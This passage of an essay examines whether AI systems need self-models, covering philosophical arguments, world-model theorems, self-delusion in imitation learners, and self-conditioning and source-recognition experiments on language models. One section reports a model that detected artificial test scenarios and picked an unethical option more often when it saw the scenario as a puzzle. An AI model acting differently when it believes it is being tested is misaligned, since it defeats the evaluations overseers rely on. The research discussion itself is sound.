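Donald Davidson connected self-awareness with belief. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he argued that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it could be mistaken, which requires the concept of belief. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he added an argument from surprise, using the example of a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin.

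1. A creature has beliefs only if it can be surprised.
2. To be surprised, it must be aware of a contrast between what it believed and what it now believes.
3. That awareness is a belief about a belief.
4. So a creature with beliefs also has beliefs about its own beliefs.

There is a much simpler kind of surprise. If a language model gives the word "empty" a low probability and "empty" comes next, its loss on that word, which information theorists call *surprisal*, is high. The model can then continue the story with an empty pocket. This requires it to represent what the pocket contains now, but not that it expected something else.

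Davidson would not have called this surprise. But the more surprise requires, the less reason there is to think every belief depends on it. A dog that digs for a bone, finds nothing and tries another spot has corrected its behaviour, and most people would say it had believed the bone was in the first spot. Davidson accepted that animals without language have no beliefs, and anyone who finds that implausible has a reason to reject his first premise.

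Still, the thought "I was wrong" can be useful. The man may have promised the coin to a friend or planned his bus ride around it. If he realises he had a false belief, he can look for other things he said or decided because of it. A system that updates only its record of the pocket would leave those mistakes in place.

### What a capable agent must know about its world

*Embedded agency* is the study of agents as parts of the world they act in. It suggests that a complete model of the world includes a model of the agent, because the agent is part of that world.

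But the forum post *Embedded World-Models* starts from the point that an agent can't hold an exact model of its environment. If describing the world takes N bits and the agent's memory is only one part of that world, the memory has fewer than N bits and must leave something out, which could be the agent itself.

In the discussion below the post, one reader appeals to a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, usually summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is weaker than this summary, which would imply that an agent with an incomplete model could not perform perfectly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that the regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. The fixed response counts as the "model", even if it is the same action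 in every state. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a newer version, in which an observer can interpret a successful regulator as having a model of its environment. This doesn't rule out other interpretations.

Richens and colleagues prove something more substantial. They consider an environment with a finite number of states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). They assume that:

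- the agent can observe the state completely and has at least two possible actions
- every state is reachable from every other
- the probabilities don't change over time
- the agent's choices are not random.

The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals that it must achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. Then anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can construct an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with

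|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot has a sticky drawer that opens on 70% of pulls. The robot can press a red button to bet that the drawer will open on at most k of its next 100 pulls, or a blue button to bet that it will open on more than k. A competent robot presses blue when k is 50 and red when k is 90. It switches near k = 70, so an observer can learn from its choices that the drawer opens about 70% of the time, without looking inside the robot.

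For a probability of 0.7 and a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.007 at depth 10,001. So an agent that can pursue long sequences of sub-goals must have an accurate model of what its actions do, even if it often fails. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also proved that the result does not hold for agents that only pursue goals they must reach with their first action, because such an agent can be optimal even when its choices give no information about the probabilities.

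*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumptions that the agent observes everything and never acts at random. An agent that randomises its choices must still learn about its environment, though the estimates recovered from it are less accurate and the proof requires δ to be below one half for such agents. Cifuentes also showed that success on a much smaller set of goals is enough.

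All these proofs recover a model of the environment. P(s′ | s, a) gives the chance that the drawer opens *if* the robot pulls it. It doesn't include how likely the robot is to pull it, how often the robot fails or what the robot knows. The failure rate δ appears in the bound, but only as the researcher's assumption about the agent. If the environment's state included the robot's battery level, the model would cover the battery too, but only as another part of the environment, like the drawer.

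Richens and colleagues also note that the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in the model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. The editing experiments on Othello-GPT found causal use, which is a stronger result.

### When the best action depends on facts about oneself

Proving that a self-model is necessary requires a task in which the right action depends on some fact about the agent. In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) considers an agent that could do better by treating an event it caused differently from the same event when it only observed it. He proves that the agent can get this benefit only if its internal state records whether it caused the event.

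For example, a robot might be looking for a key that is equally likely to be in the box or the drawer, and find a note that reads "the key is in the drawer". If someone who had looked wrote the note, and such notes are right 80% of the time, the chance that the key is in the drawer rises to 0.8. If the robot wrote the note earlier as a guess, the chance should stay at 0.5. The words are the same in both cases, so the robot needs to know who wrote them. A system that doesn't keep track of which actions were its own can mistake them for evidence, and researchers have proved that this can happen in sequence models.

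The theorem is close to a truism, because an agent can't respond to a difference it doesn't register, but it is useful because it makes the condition explicit. The condition fails in Othello, which is why Othello-GPT could do well without the distinction. When the condition holds, a single bit or a name on the note is enough to satisfy the theorem, so it supports source separation but nothing more demanding.

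*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a stronger requirement for a more unusual task. A program that can make any specified change to its own code must be able to produce a complete description of itself, because when asked to change nothing, its correct output is its own code. The program can't store an exact copy of all its code inside itself, since a part is shorter than the whole, so it has to generate the description. The theorem assumes that the program gets none of its code from outside. A program that can open the file containing its code doesn't need an internal self-description, and neither does a program that only needs to find a key.

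### Predictive learners that act

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the brain to argue that prediction leads to self-models. In the forum series *Intuitive Self-Models* (2024), he says the cortex learns to predict its inputs by building models of whatever produces them. Some of those inputs come from the brain's own activity, so some of the models represent the brain itself. Byrnes stresses that these models can be useful for prediction without being accurate.

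The argument is about what a system is likely to learn, and it depends on the system's actions affecting what it later has to predict. A baby's actions do this constantly. When the baby moves its hand, the image of the hand moves too. In ordinary next-token training, the model's predictions don't affect the next token, which comes from the training text. If the model gives a high probability to "drawer" but the author wrote "box", the next token is still "box". The model's outputs do affect what it later has to predict when it generates text itself, or when its developers train it on the results of its own actions.

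Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give a mathematical account of agents that predict themselves. An ordinary planning agent predicts what it will perceive given what it does:

P(percepts | actions)

It treats its own actions as choices that come from outside the model. Their agents predict both together:

P(actions, percepts)

Such an agent is uncertain about both itself and its surroundings, and it can learn about one from the other. If it believes that another agent resembles it, its own choice is evidence about what that agent will do.

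Self-prediction can change which action looks best. Suppose two similar agents each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. Let q be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence expects 3q points from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from refusing, so cooperating looks better when q is above 5/7. In standard game theory, refusing is the better choice whatever q is, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Philosophers still disagree about which reasoning is rational, so the example shows that self-prediction can change behaviour, but not that it always improves it.

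Meulemans and colleagues note that current AI agents built on language models already predict actions and percepts jointly, since both appear in one stream of tokens. But a model can predict its own actions the same way it predicts anyone else's, as events in a transcript. Bennett makes the related point that a system can predict itself and still fail to attribute events to the right cause.

### Weighing errors by their reliability

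Another argument comes from *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when a prediction is wrong. A good predictor should not trust every error equally. For a single quantity, such as the temperature of a room, the standard correction is

new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction), with K = v / (v + r).

Here v is the variance of the prediction, which measures the prediction's uncertainty, and r is the variance of the sensor's noise. If the predicted temperature is 20 degrees with v = 4, and a good thermometer with r = 1 reads 23, then K is 0.8 and the new estimate is 22.4. With a worse thermometer (r = 4), the estimate is 21.5.

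One could argue that correcting errors well requires self-representation, because v describes the predictor's own uncertainty and r may describe the noise in its own eyes or ears. But the calculation uses v only to estimate the temperature, so the same reply applies as for the probability of 0.42 in the two-box example. The noise r can be a constant that the system learned and never examines.

The argument is stronger when an instrument's reliability changes. A robot whose camera lens fogs up should trust the camera less until the lens clears, so it benefits from representing the state of its lens. But if it relied on somebody else's camera, it could benefit in the same way from representing the fog on that one. The robot needs information about an instrument, which in this case happens to be part of the robot.

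### What other people think of you

In a chess game described in the 2026 forum post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a player leaves a piece undefended and the opponent fails to notice. The player makes the next move quickly and casually, since a long pause might alert the opponent. To decide how fast to play, the player has to consider how they look from the other side of the board. The general argument is:

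1. What other people do depends partly on what they believe about you.
2. To predict them well, you therefore have to represent their beliefs about you.
3. Those beliefs are about you, so you need some representation of yourself.

A comment on *Embedded World-Models* makes the same point about poker, where a good model of an opponent has to include the opponent's model of your strategy. Games like these do require a self-model, but only a limited kind. If Anna thinks that you took the key, you can work this out from what she saw you do. You need to represent yourself as a character in the scene, but you could do that from a recording, with no special access to your own thoughts.

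Bennett argues for a stronger conclusion with a simulation in which a sender must convey a symbol to a listener without knowing how the listener decodes messages. Senders that relied on the decoding they had learned in training succeeded 18.5% of the time. Those that first sent two well-chosen test messages succeeded 92.6% of the time, close to the 96.1% achieved by senders that knew the listener's code. Bennett holds that using the listener's responses in this way requires a "second-order self". The simulation directly shows that the sender benefits from learning about the listener, and calling this a kind of self is a further theoretical step.

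The *Self-predictors* post also claims that metacognition is *convergent*, meaning that systems trained in different ways will tend to develop it. Its main analogy is human evolution. On one theory, people became intelligent largely because they had to deal with one another, which meant imagining how others saw them. Developers train language models to please users, which should similarly reward these systems for modelling what users expect of them.

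The post's main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro in tests by researchers at Google DeepMind. The model often identified scenarios as artificial. It tended to avoid an unethical option when it described the scenario as a trap, but was more likely to choose it when it described the scenario as a puzzle or a simulation. This suggests that the model's representation of what the testers wanted affected its choices. A model could represent what testers want from an AI system without representing much about itself, so the example is only weak evidence of metacognition.

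The evolutionary comparison has problems too. The post acknowledges that some primates live in large groups and never developed anything like human intelligence, so social life isn't enough to produce it. The post also acknowledges that there is still no full mathematical model of self-predicting agents. Convergence is therefore a reasonable but unproven hypothesis about systems trained through interaction with people, with little evidence for it so far.

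### Training on text by earlier models

Even ordinary next-token training could lead to self-modelling by a different route. The internet now contains a great deal of text written by language models, and some of it ends up in the training data of later ones. To predict such text, a new model has to predict what a similar model would write. It might do this with little computation by recognising the author as a system like itself and relying on its own tendencies.

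The reward for recognising the author is real. Suppose that at some point in a text, earlier models would use a certain word 60% of the time and human writers 20% of the time. If the new model takes the text for human writing and gives the word a probability of 0.2, its average loss at that point is higher than necessary by

0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.38.

But the same calculation applies to any author with distinctive habits. Recognising a poet's style would reduce the loss in the same way, and nobody would call that self-awareness. The training data also includes text by earlier and related models, but none by the finished version of the new model.

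The shortcut might not need a self-model either. If the new model's ordinary processing already leads it to the words a similar model would choose, it will predict them well without representing the resemblance. A self-model would help if the new model had to switch between predicting people and predicting systems like itself, and if storing "this author works as I do" were easier than learning the author's habits separately. Whether that happens has to be tested. The argument is a reason to look for self-models in systems trained on a lot of machine-written text, but such training could equally produce only a good model of a familiar author.

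### Necessary, useful or likely to be learned

| Source of the argument | What it supports | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's "I think" | Necessary, if the argument works | The subject must be able to recognise its representations as its own |
| Strawson's observer | Useful | The observer's own movements change what it perceives |
| Davidson's surprise | Useful | Earlier statements or plans depend on a belief that turned out false |
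| Bennett's note of who caused an event | Necessary | The same event calls for different responses depending on who caused it |
| Complete self-modification | Necessary | The program can't get its code from outside |
| Reliability of errors | Useful | The system's own sensors become more or less reliable |
| Other people's beliefs about you | Necessary in some games, and likely to be learned | Others act on what they believe about the system, and training rewards predicting them |
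| Byrnes's predictive learner | Likely to be learned | The system's actions affect what it must predict during training |
| Text by earlier models | Possibly learned | Treating the author as similar is easier than learning its habits |

The Richens theorem is missing from the table because it supports a different conclusion, that broadly capable agents need a model of their *environment*.

None of these conditions holds for a reader who follows a story about a key and a box and answers questions about it. The reader didn't move the key, nobody in the story has beliefs about the reader, and the text is the same whatever the reader expects. The strongest form of Kant's argument would still apply if it were sound, but the Apperception Engine is good evidence that it isn't. These arguments therefore give no convincing reason to think that the basic task of tracking facts in a text requires a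 self-model.

The conditions start to hold when the system acts. An assistant that moves files, writes notes and talks to people has to track which changes it made and which claims it originated, and the people it talks to have opinions about what it knows. Such a system needs a record of its own contributions, but training won't necessarily give it one. If other authors wrote all of its training text, training did little to teach it to tell its own words from other people's.

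## When a model takes its own output as evidence

A robot that mistakes its own guess for someone else's report becomes too confident. A model that learned to act by predicting other people's behaviour can make the same mistake with every action it takes. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *self-delusion* and explains when it happens. The paper opens with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos instead, and the assistant agrees, but it says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question.

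### The prize and the frog

The smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. Then

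P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = ½, and P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, otherwise 0.

As a spectator, the model does well. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1,

so the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right.

Now the model plays the game itself, without information about where the prize is. It chooses by sampling from its own predictions, which amounts to picking a box at random. If it picks box 1 and updates on this choice as it did on the expert's, it again assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being in that box. It would do the same for box 2 if it had picked that one, but half the time the box it picks will contain a frog.

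The error comes from P(a | θ), which describes how the expert's choice depends on the prize. The model's choice didn't depend on the prize at all. The *do-operator*, from the theory of causality, expresses this difference. Writing do(a) means that the action came from outside the process that normally produces it. To calculate with it, we replace the rule that normally produces the action with one that ignores θ, and keep every other rule. If Q(a) is the probability that the model picks box a, then

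P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (Q(1) × ½) / (Q(1) × ½ + Q(1) × ½) = ½.

Q(1) cancels, so the choice says nothing about where the prize is. The rule for what a box contains hasn't changed, which gives

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. It just can't learn anything from having opened it.

Evidence from the world doesn't always correct the mistake. In another example, a slot machine has five arms. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A model imitates the expert without knowing the best arm, and starts by pulling arm 3. If it counts this pull as evidence, the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other arm, go up by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If arm 3 then pays nothing, the odds go down by a factor of 3. Overall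 the odds have doubled, so the model is more confident in arm 3 after losing on it than it was before the pull.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. In one run where the model counted its own pulls as evidence, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won five times. In another it mostly pulled a different wrong arm, and in the third it happened to settle on the best one. When the model treated its past pulls as interventions, it tried at least four of the five arms in all three runs and came to favour the best.

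### When the choice is harmless or informative

The prize's location is a hidden *confounder*, a fact that affects both the expert's action and what happens next. If the model can see the location, both calculations give the same answer, because the action adds no information about it. The difference is also small when the rest of the history makes the hidden fact nearly certain. Ortega and colleagues expect this to limit the harm in many practical settings.

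This helps explain why Othello-GPT performed so well when experimenters replaced its moves. The random games it trained on had no confounder, since each move depended only on the board, which follows from the earlier moves. Championship moves also depend on the players' skill and plans. A strange move could therefore give a network false evidence about the players, which may be another reason the championship network did badly after replacements.

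The order of cause and effect matters too. If a host waits for the player's choice and then puts the prize in that box, choosing box 1 determines where the prize is. Similarly, when a model writes in a story that the key is in the drawer, writing that sentence makes it true. Writing the same sentence in answer to a question about a real drawer doesn't affect where the key is. So a label for "words I wrote" isn't enough, because the model also has to represent whether those words could have made the fact true.

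### Training signals that teach the distinction

Ortega and colleagues describe a training method that removes the error. In each training game the expert sees the hidden fact and the model doesn't. The model learns from two kinds of signal:

- *Factual teaching* covers observations. The model predicts what the world will do next, and its loss depends on the probability it gave to what happened.
- *Counterfactual teaching* covers actions. The model samples an action of its own, which goes into the history. The expert then reveals what it would have done at that point, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action.

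To see why this works, suppose a player has to name a box twice before opening one. In records of the expert, "box 1" always follows "box 1". In the new training, the model's first choice is a guess. After the model says "box 1", the expert names box 1 in half the games and box 2 in the other half, so the prediction with the lowest loss is one half. Ortega and colleagues prove the general result. At the lowest loss,

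P(aₜ | a₁…aₜ₋₁, o₁…oₜ₋₁) = Q(aₜ | do(a₁…aₜ₋₁), o₁…oₜ₋₁),

where P is the model, Q describes the expert and the world, and the o's are observations. There is no do-operator on the left. The model is still an ordinary predictor, and it learns to discount its own actions because they carry no information about the hidden fact in its training data.

The need for source separation therefore shows that some kinds of training data are insufficient, not that training itself is. If a recorded expert opened box 1 and the model picks box 2, the recording can't show what the expert would do next. Another recording that starts with box 2 may come from a game with the prize somewhere else. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of events has this limitation, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes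 a later proof about *on-policy* training, in which a model learns from situations that its own actions produced. Such a model can eventually match an expert who has extra information, while models trained on recordings come to rely on misleading features.

Similar failures occur in machines that learn by imitation. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a driving system trained on recordings that show the dashboard as well as the road. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking for a moment, so the system learns to brake whenever the dashboard brake light is on. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a "copycat" version, in which a system learns to repeat its previous action. Each version has needed its own fix, and the only general remedy, asking an expert for advice while the machine acts,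 is expensive.

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions. Ortega and colleagues point out that a model would have to learn what each token implies in both roles, almost as if "tacos" from the user and "tacos" from itself were two different words. Chat formats already mark who wrote what, so the label is available, but experiments are needed to show whether models use it properly.

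### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word and the model adds its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and almost every model got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the most reliable model in the main comparison, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model that was right on 99% of turns would take 69 turns to reach that point.

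Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. This could be because the text was getting longer, or because it contained more of the model's own errors. To separate these possible causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories of the model's answers, with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

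When the history contained no errors, larger models did better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in the largest models. This is *self-conditioning*, in which a model makes more errors because its context contains its own earlier errors.

The prize-or-frog argument may explain this, with the author's carefulness as the hidden fact. Suppose 90% of the people who write such totals are careful and make mistakes 1% of the time, while the other 10% are careless and make them 40% of the time. Before seeing any answers, a good predictor assigns a mistake a probability of 0.05. After one mistake, the chance that the author is careless rises to 0.82, and the chance of a mistake on the next turn rises to 0.33. This is a sensible prediction about a stranger's work, but a model meant to get the total right shouldn't use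 it to choose its own next answer. Sinha and colleagues give a similar explanation, that models tend to produce the most likely continuation of whatever came before. Their main experiment doesn't test whether authorship matters, because it didn't include the same errors under someone else's name.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation. Their written reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so the models may have ignored those answers. Removing old turns from the context helped a model that didn't reason, which supports the second explanation, though removing turns only works when the task depends only on the latest total.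 Telling models to check their earlier answers was less effective, because some ran out of context and others made arithmetic errors while checking.

Reasoning doesn't protect a model from every error in its context. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on hard problems, giving them a wrong draft solution to check before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5's stayed at about 88%. Many models still did worse when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. In a puzzle where the goal is to write a formula that makes 24 from four numbers, attempts made after seeing a wrong draft were closer in structure to that draft than attempts made without one.

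Most of those drafts came from other models and appeared as material to check rather than as the model's own words, so source separation couldn't have removed the effect. Some of what looks like self-conditioning is probably a broader tendency to follow whatever is in the context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) also suggests that being good at a problem gives a model limited protection against errors in the context. For Gemma2 9B, accuracy on a problem without such errors correlated only weakly (0.30) with accuracy after two wrong assistant turns, and not at all with accuracy after ten. After a single user error the correlation was 0.39, similar to that after two assistant errors.

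An error in the middle of a model's reasoning doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning and made it continue from there. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45% of cases, corrected the error in 27%, and ended with a wrong answer in the other 28%.

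A model's own answer can affect the next one even when neither is a mistake. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn after a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and measured how the probability of "Yes" changed for another question about chess. The two versions differed by one token. In all 22 models, much of the effect passed through a single direction in the activations that was the same across topics. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect.

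This need not be a delusion, because the main prompt asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a survey. Each answer helps define that adult, just as a sentence in a story establishes where the key is, so it makes sense for later answers to be consistent with it. This defence is weaker for the ordinary assistant prompt that Armstrong also tested. The experiments also don't show that the direction marks an answer as the model's own, since the same "Yes" from another speaker might have a similar effect.

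### Wrong facts in long tasks

Self-conditioning makes new errors more likely, but one error can also do lasting damage when a model keeps building on it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested this with a ledger of 400 records. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B had to write some details of each record and how many records it had processed so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

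Serval then changed one of the model's own lines to make the count ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it, although every record was still in its context. In another 20 runs, each later message began with a reminder of the true count, and the model returned to the right number within two steps.

The model may have been adding one to whatever number came last, which the task encouraged, rather than treating the false number as a fact about the ledger. Adding one is efficient and usually right, but it makes the previous output the only record of the state. This record was also fragile, and the count went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval put irrelevant text before every message. In a shorter version of this test, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder and in none with an exact reminder before each message. A single reminder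 after the first error was much less reliable, and in five of those 15 runs the count never recovered.

The model also had to flag records it had seen before, and it got worse at this without any interference. It wrongly flagged one of 3,860 new records in the first 200 steps and 39 of 3,740 in the second 200. Serval's design can't separate the effect of a longer text from that of having more records to confuse, but in either case the model failed to keep track of outside information. Better knowledge of its own output wouldn't obviously help with that.

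Real work has more complicated states. In *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the state of a data analysis includes the current filters, definitions and intermediate results. The benchmark's 68 tasks have about 33 requests each, and many requests depend on much earlier ones. In an analysis of film markets, for example, request 24 is for the latest list of top markets, but with the scores as they were at request 12, before a penalty changed them.

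The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of requests correctly. Across the models, accuracy fell by almost 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a task to the last. Later requests depend on more earlier results, so they would be harder even for a model whose reliability never changed. But when Xu and colleagues classified the errors, the largest group was steps that were correct in themselves but used a wrong result from earlier. Models also checked less as tasks went on, taking about four fewer steps per request by the end.

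In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues cleared the variables from the programming environment partway through a task but left the conversation in place. Clearing them helped slightly on tasks where a model had been doing badly and hurt a lot on tasks where it had been doing well. It may have removed bad results in the first case and good ones in the second. Some of the pattern could also be chance, since a second attempt tends to go better after an unusually bad run and worse after an unusually good one, whether or not anyone clears anything.

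Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three tests of AI agents. They estimated that 20% of the failures in one test, 33% in another and 48% in the third had causes resembling self-conditioning. The figures are rough because they come from reading descriptions of failures and judging whether an agent had been misled by its own earlier output. An agent stuck in a loop, for example, may have repeated an error because of its history, or because it still couldn't find a better action.

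### Whether models recognise their own text

A model can't discount its own words unless something distinguishes them from other text. In a conversation, the format shows which words are the model's. Without the format, most models are bad at recognizing their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) had ten models write short texts and then asked each model which of the ten had written each one. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, about 98% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model. The models' explanations suggest that they associated good writing with those names.

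Passing that test takes more than the prize-or-frog game requires. A player needs to know that it chose the box a moment ago, not that its style of choosing is typical of Claude. A closer test is to insert words into a model's turn during a conversation and ask whether it wrote them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with harmless preferences. If a model consistently preferred small independent games to blockbusters, for instance, they inserted an argument for blockbusters into its answer. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of such insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing its own text. With the most helpful prompting, it identified 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

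Some of this success came from clues that have little to do with authorship. Models spotted insertions more easily when another model had rephrased them. In transcripts of programming work, Claude Opus 4.5 relied partly on hidden formatting tags that the test software had added by accident. Other models were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. When models only had to continue a conversation, almost none mentioned that someone had replaced one of their turns. This last result matters more for tracking facts, because users rarely ask an assistant whether it wrote its last message.

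A model might still react to its own text without mentioning it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the *entropy* of models' predictions:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the entropy H is low when the model gives most of the probability to a few of them. Llama-3.1-70B was given its own answers to 20 prompts and four other models' answers to the same prompts. Its entropy was clearly lowest on its own answers, and each of the other four models also had its lowest entropy on its own. The base version of Llama, trained only to predict the next token in ordinary text, showed no such difference.

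Another model, OLMo-3, has public versions from each stage of its training, so researchers can see when the effect appears. It was essentially absent after next-token training and appeared when the developers trained the model on example answers, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning made it stronger. This fits the argument that a model gains little from singling out its own text when it is trained to predict other people's. More surprisingly, the first two stages after next-token training didn't use the model's own output, so the effect doesn't require on-policy training.

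A model that recognises its own text may still treat it as evidence, and lower entropy could even be a sign that it does. In the prize-or-frog game, the delusion is growing more certain after one's own choice. But a model can also be certain of its next word because it has settled on what to say, without being any more certain about the world, and entropy can't distinguish the two. The lower entropy may not even involve recognition, since a model's own text consists of words it gave high probability. G. and Lindsey found that raising or lowering an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was moved the entropy of the next prediction in the same direction.

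The researchers found a different process when they asked Llama directly whether someone had inserted the start of its answer. If the prompt was "Think of a food" and the inserted text began "Haggis is", the model usually answered yes. When they replaced the stored activations for the prompt with those from a prompt asking for a description of haggis, the model stopped reporting an insertion. When the model had freely chosen a food, replacing the stored activations could make it report its own answer as inserted, and this worked for all eight topics they tried. So the model was comparing the text with a stored record of the topic it had been about to discuss. Lindsey had similarly concluded that Claude models check what they have written against an earlier intention.

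### Whether a source label is self-awareness

Ortega and colleagues compare their solution to the copy of a motor command that helps an animal tell the effects of its own movements from outside events. Scientists have proposed that this copy is why people can't tickle themselves.

A label for "my output" is enough to separate sources, and it counts as a self-model in the broadest sense because it represents something about the system. Calling it self-awareness would stretch the word, since an account book with a column for initials contains the same information. In a chat, the software around the model writes the label, and the model only has to read it. The comparison with a stored intention is closer to self-awareness, because it uses a record of the model's own processing that nobody typed into the conversation. But Llama made that comparison when someone asked about inserted text, and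 nobody has shown that it does so whenever it needs to decide how much to trust an earlier statement.

The label isn't quite the right information, either. In the prize-or-frog game, it matters that the model chose the box only because the model didn't know where the prize was. Another model's choice would be equally worthless as evidence if that model didn't know.

A system's own words can also be good evidence. Suppose a robot looks in a drawer, sees the key, writes "the key is in the drawer" and later loses its record of having looked. The note is then its only evidence of what it saw, and a rule to ignore its own output would discard it. The do-operator gives the right answer in Ortega and colleagues' examples because the model still has every past observation in its history, so its own actions can't add any information. Once an assistant deletes or summarises old parts of its context,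 it no longer has every observation, and its own output can add information.

Suppose the robot writes half of its notes about the key's location after looking and the other half by guessing between two equally likely places. A note marked only with the robot's name is then right 75% of the time. If the robot also marks each note "seen" or "guessed", the "seen" notes are always right and the "guessed" notes are right half the time. To add the correct mark, the robot has to register whether it knew where the key was when it wrote the note.

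## Whether a model knows what it knows

A robot that marks its notes "seen" or "guessed" needs some record of what information it had when it wrote them. A language model has a similar problem with the facts stored in its weights. If someone asks who directed a film, the model can write a fluent answer whether it has learned the name or only what directors' names look like. To treat the two cases differently, it needs an internal signal that depends on whether it has learned the name, which counts as a self-model in the broad sense. How simple this self-model can be, and whether next-token training produces it, are open questions.

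### Why prediction rewards calibration but not silence

Training penalises false confidence because average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If a particular word comes next 30% of the time, a model predicting whether it will has an average loss of about 1.64 when it gives the word a probability of 0.9, and about 0.61 when it gives it 0.3. A model whose probabilities match the actual frequencies is *calibrated*. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger language models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format.

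A calibrated model that doesn't know a film director's name has to spread its probability over many names, but this doesn't lead it to write "I don't know". People who write "The film's director is" usually know the name and go on to give it, so the best prediction is a name, even if the model can't determine which one. The training text reflects what its authors knew, so the model's ignorance affects only how widely it should spread its probability.

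Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical version of this problem. They compare producing a true statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can act as a judge by accepting statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. For a calibrated model, and leaving out some small correction terms,

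share of false outputs ≥ 2 × error rate of the judge.

Where a model can't tell true statements from false ones, it must produce some false ones. Birthdays are an example, because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model (one that has had only next-token training) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This follows from an old result in statistics, that the share of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. A model could avoid all such errors by refusing every question, but it would be a poor predictor of text.

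Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability c earns c points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then pays on average when

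c − (1 − c) t/(1 − t) > 0,

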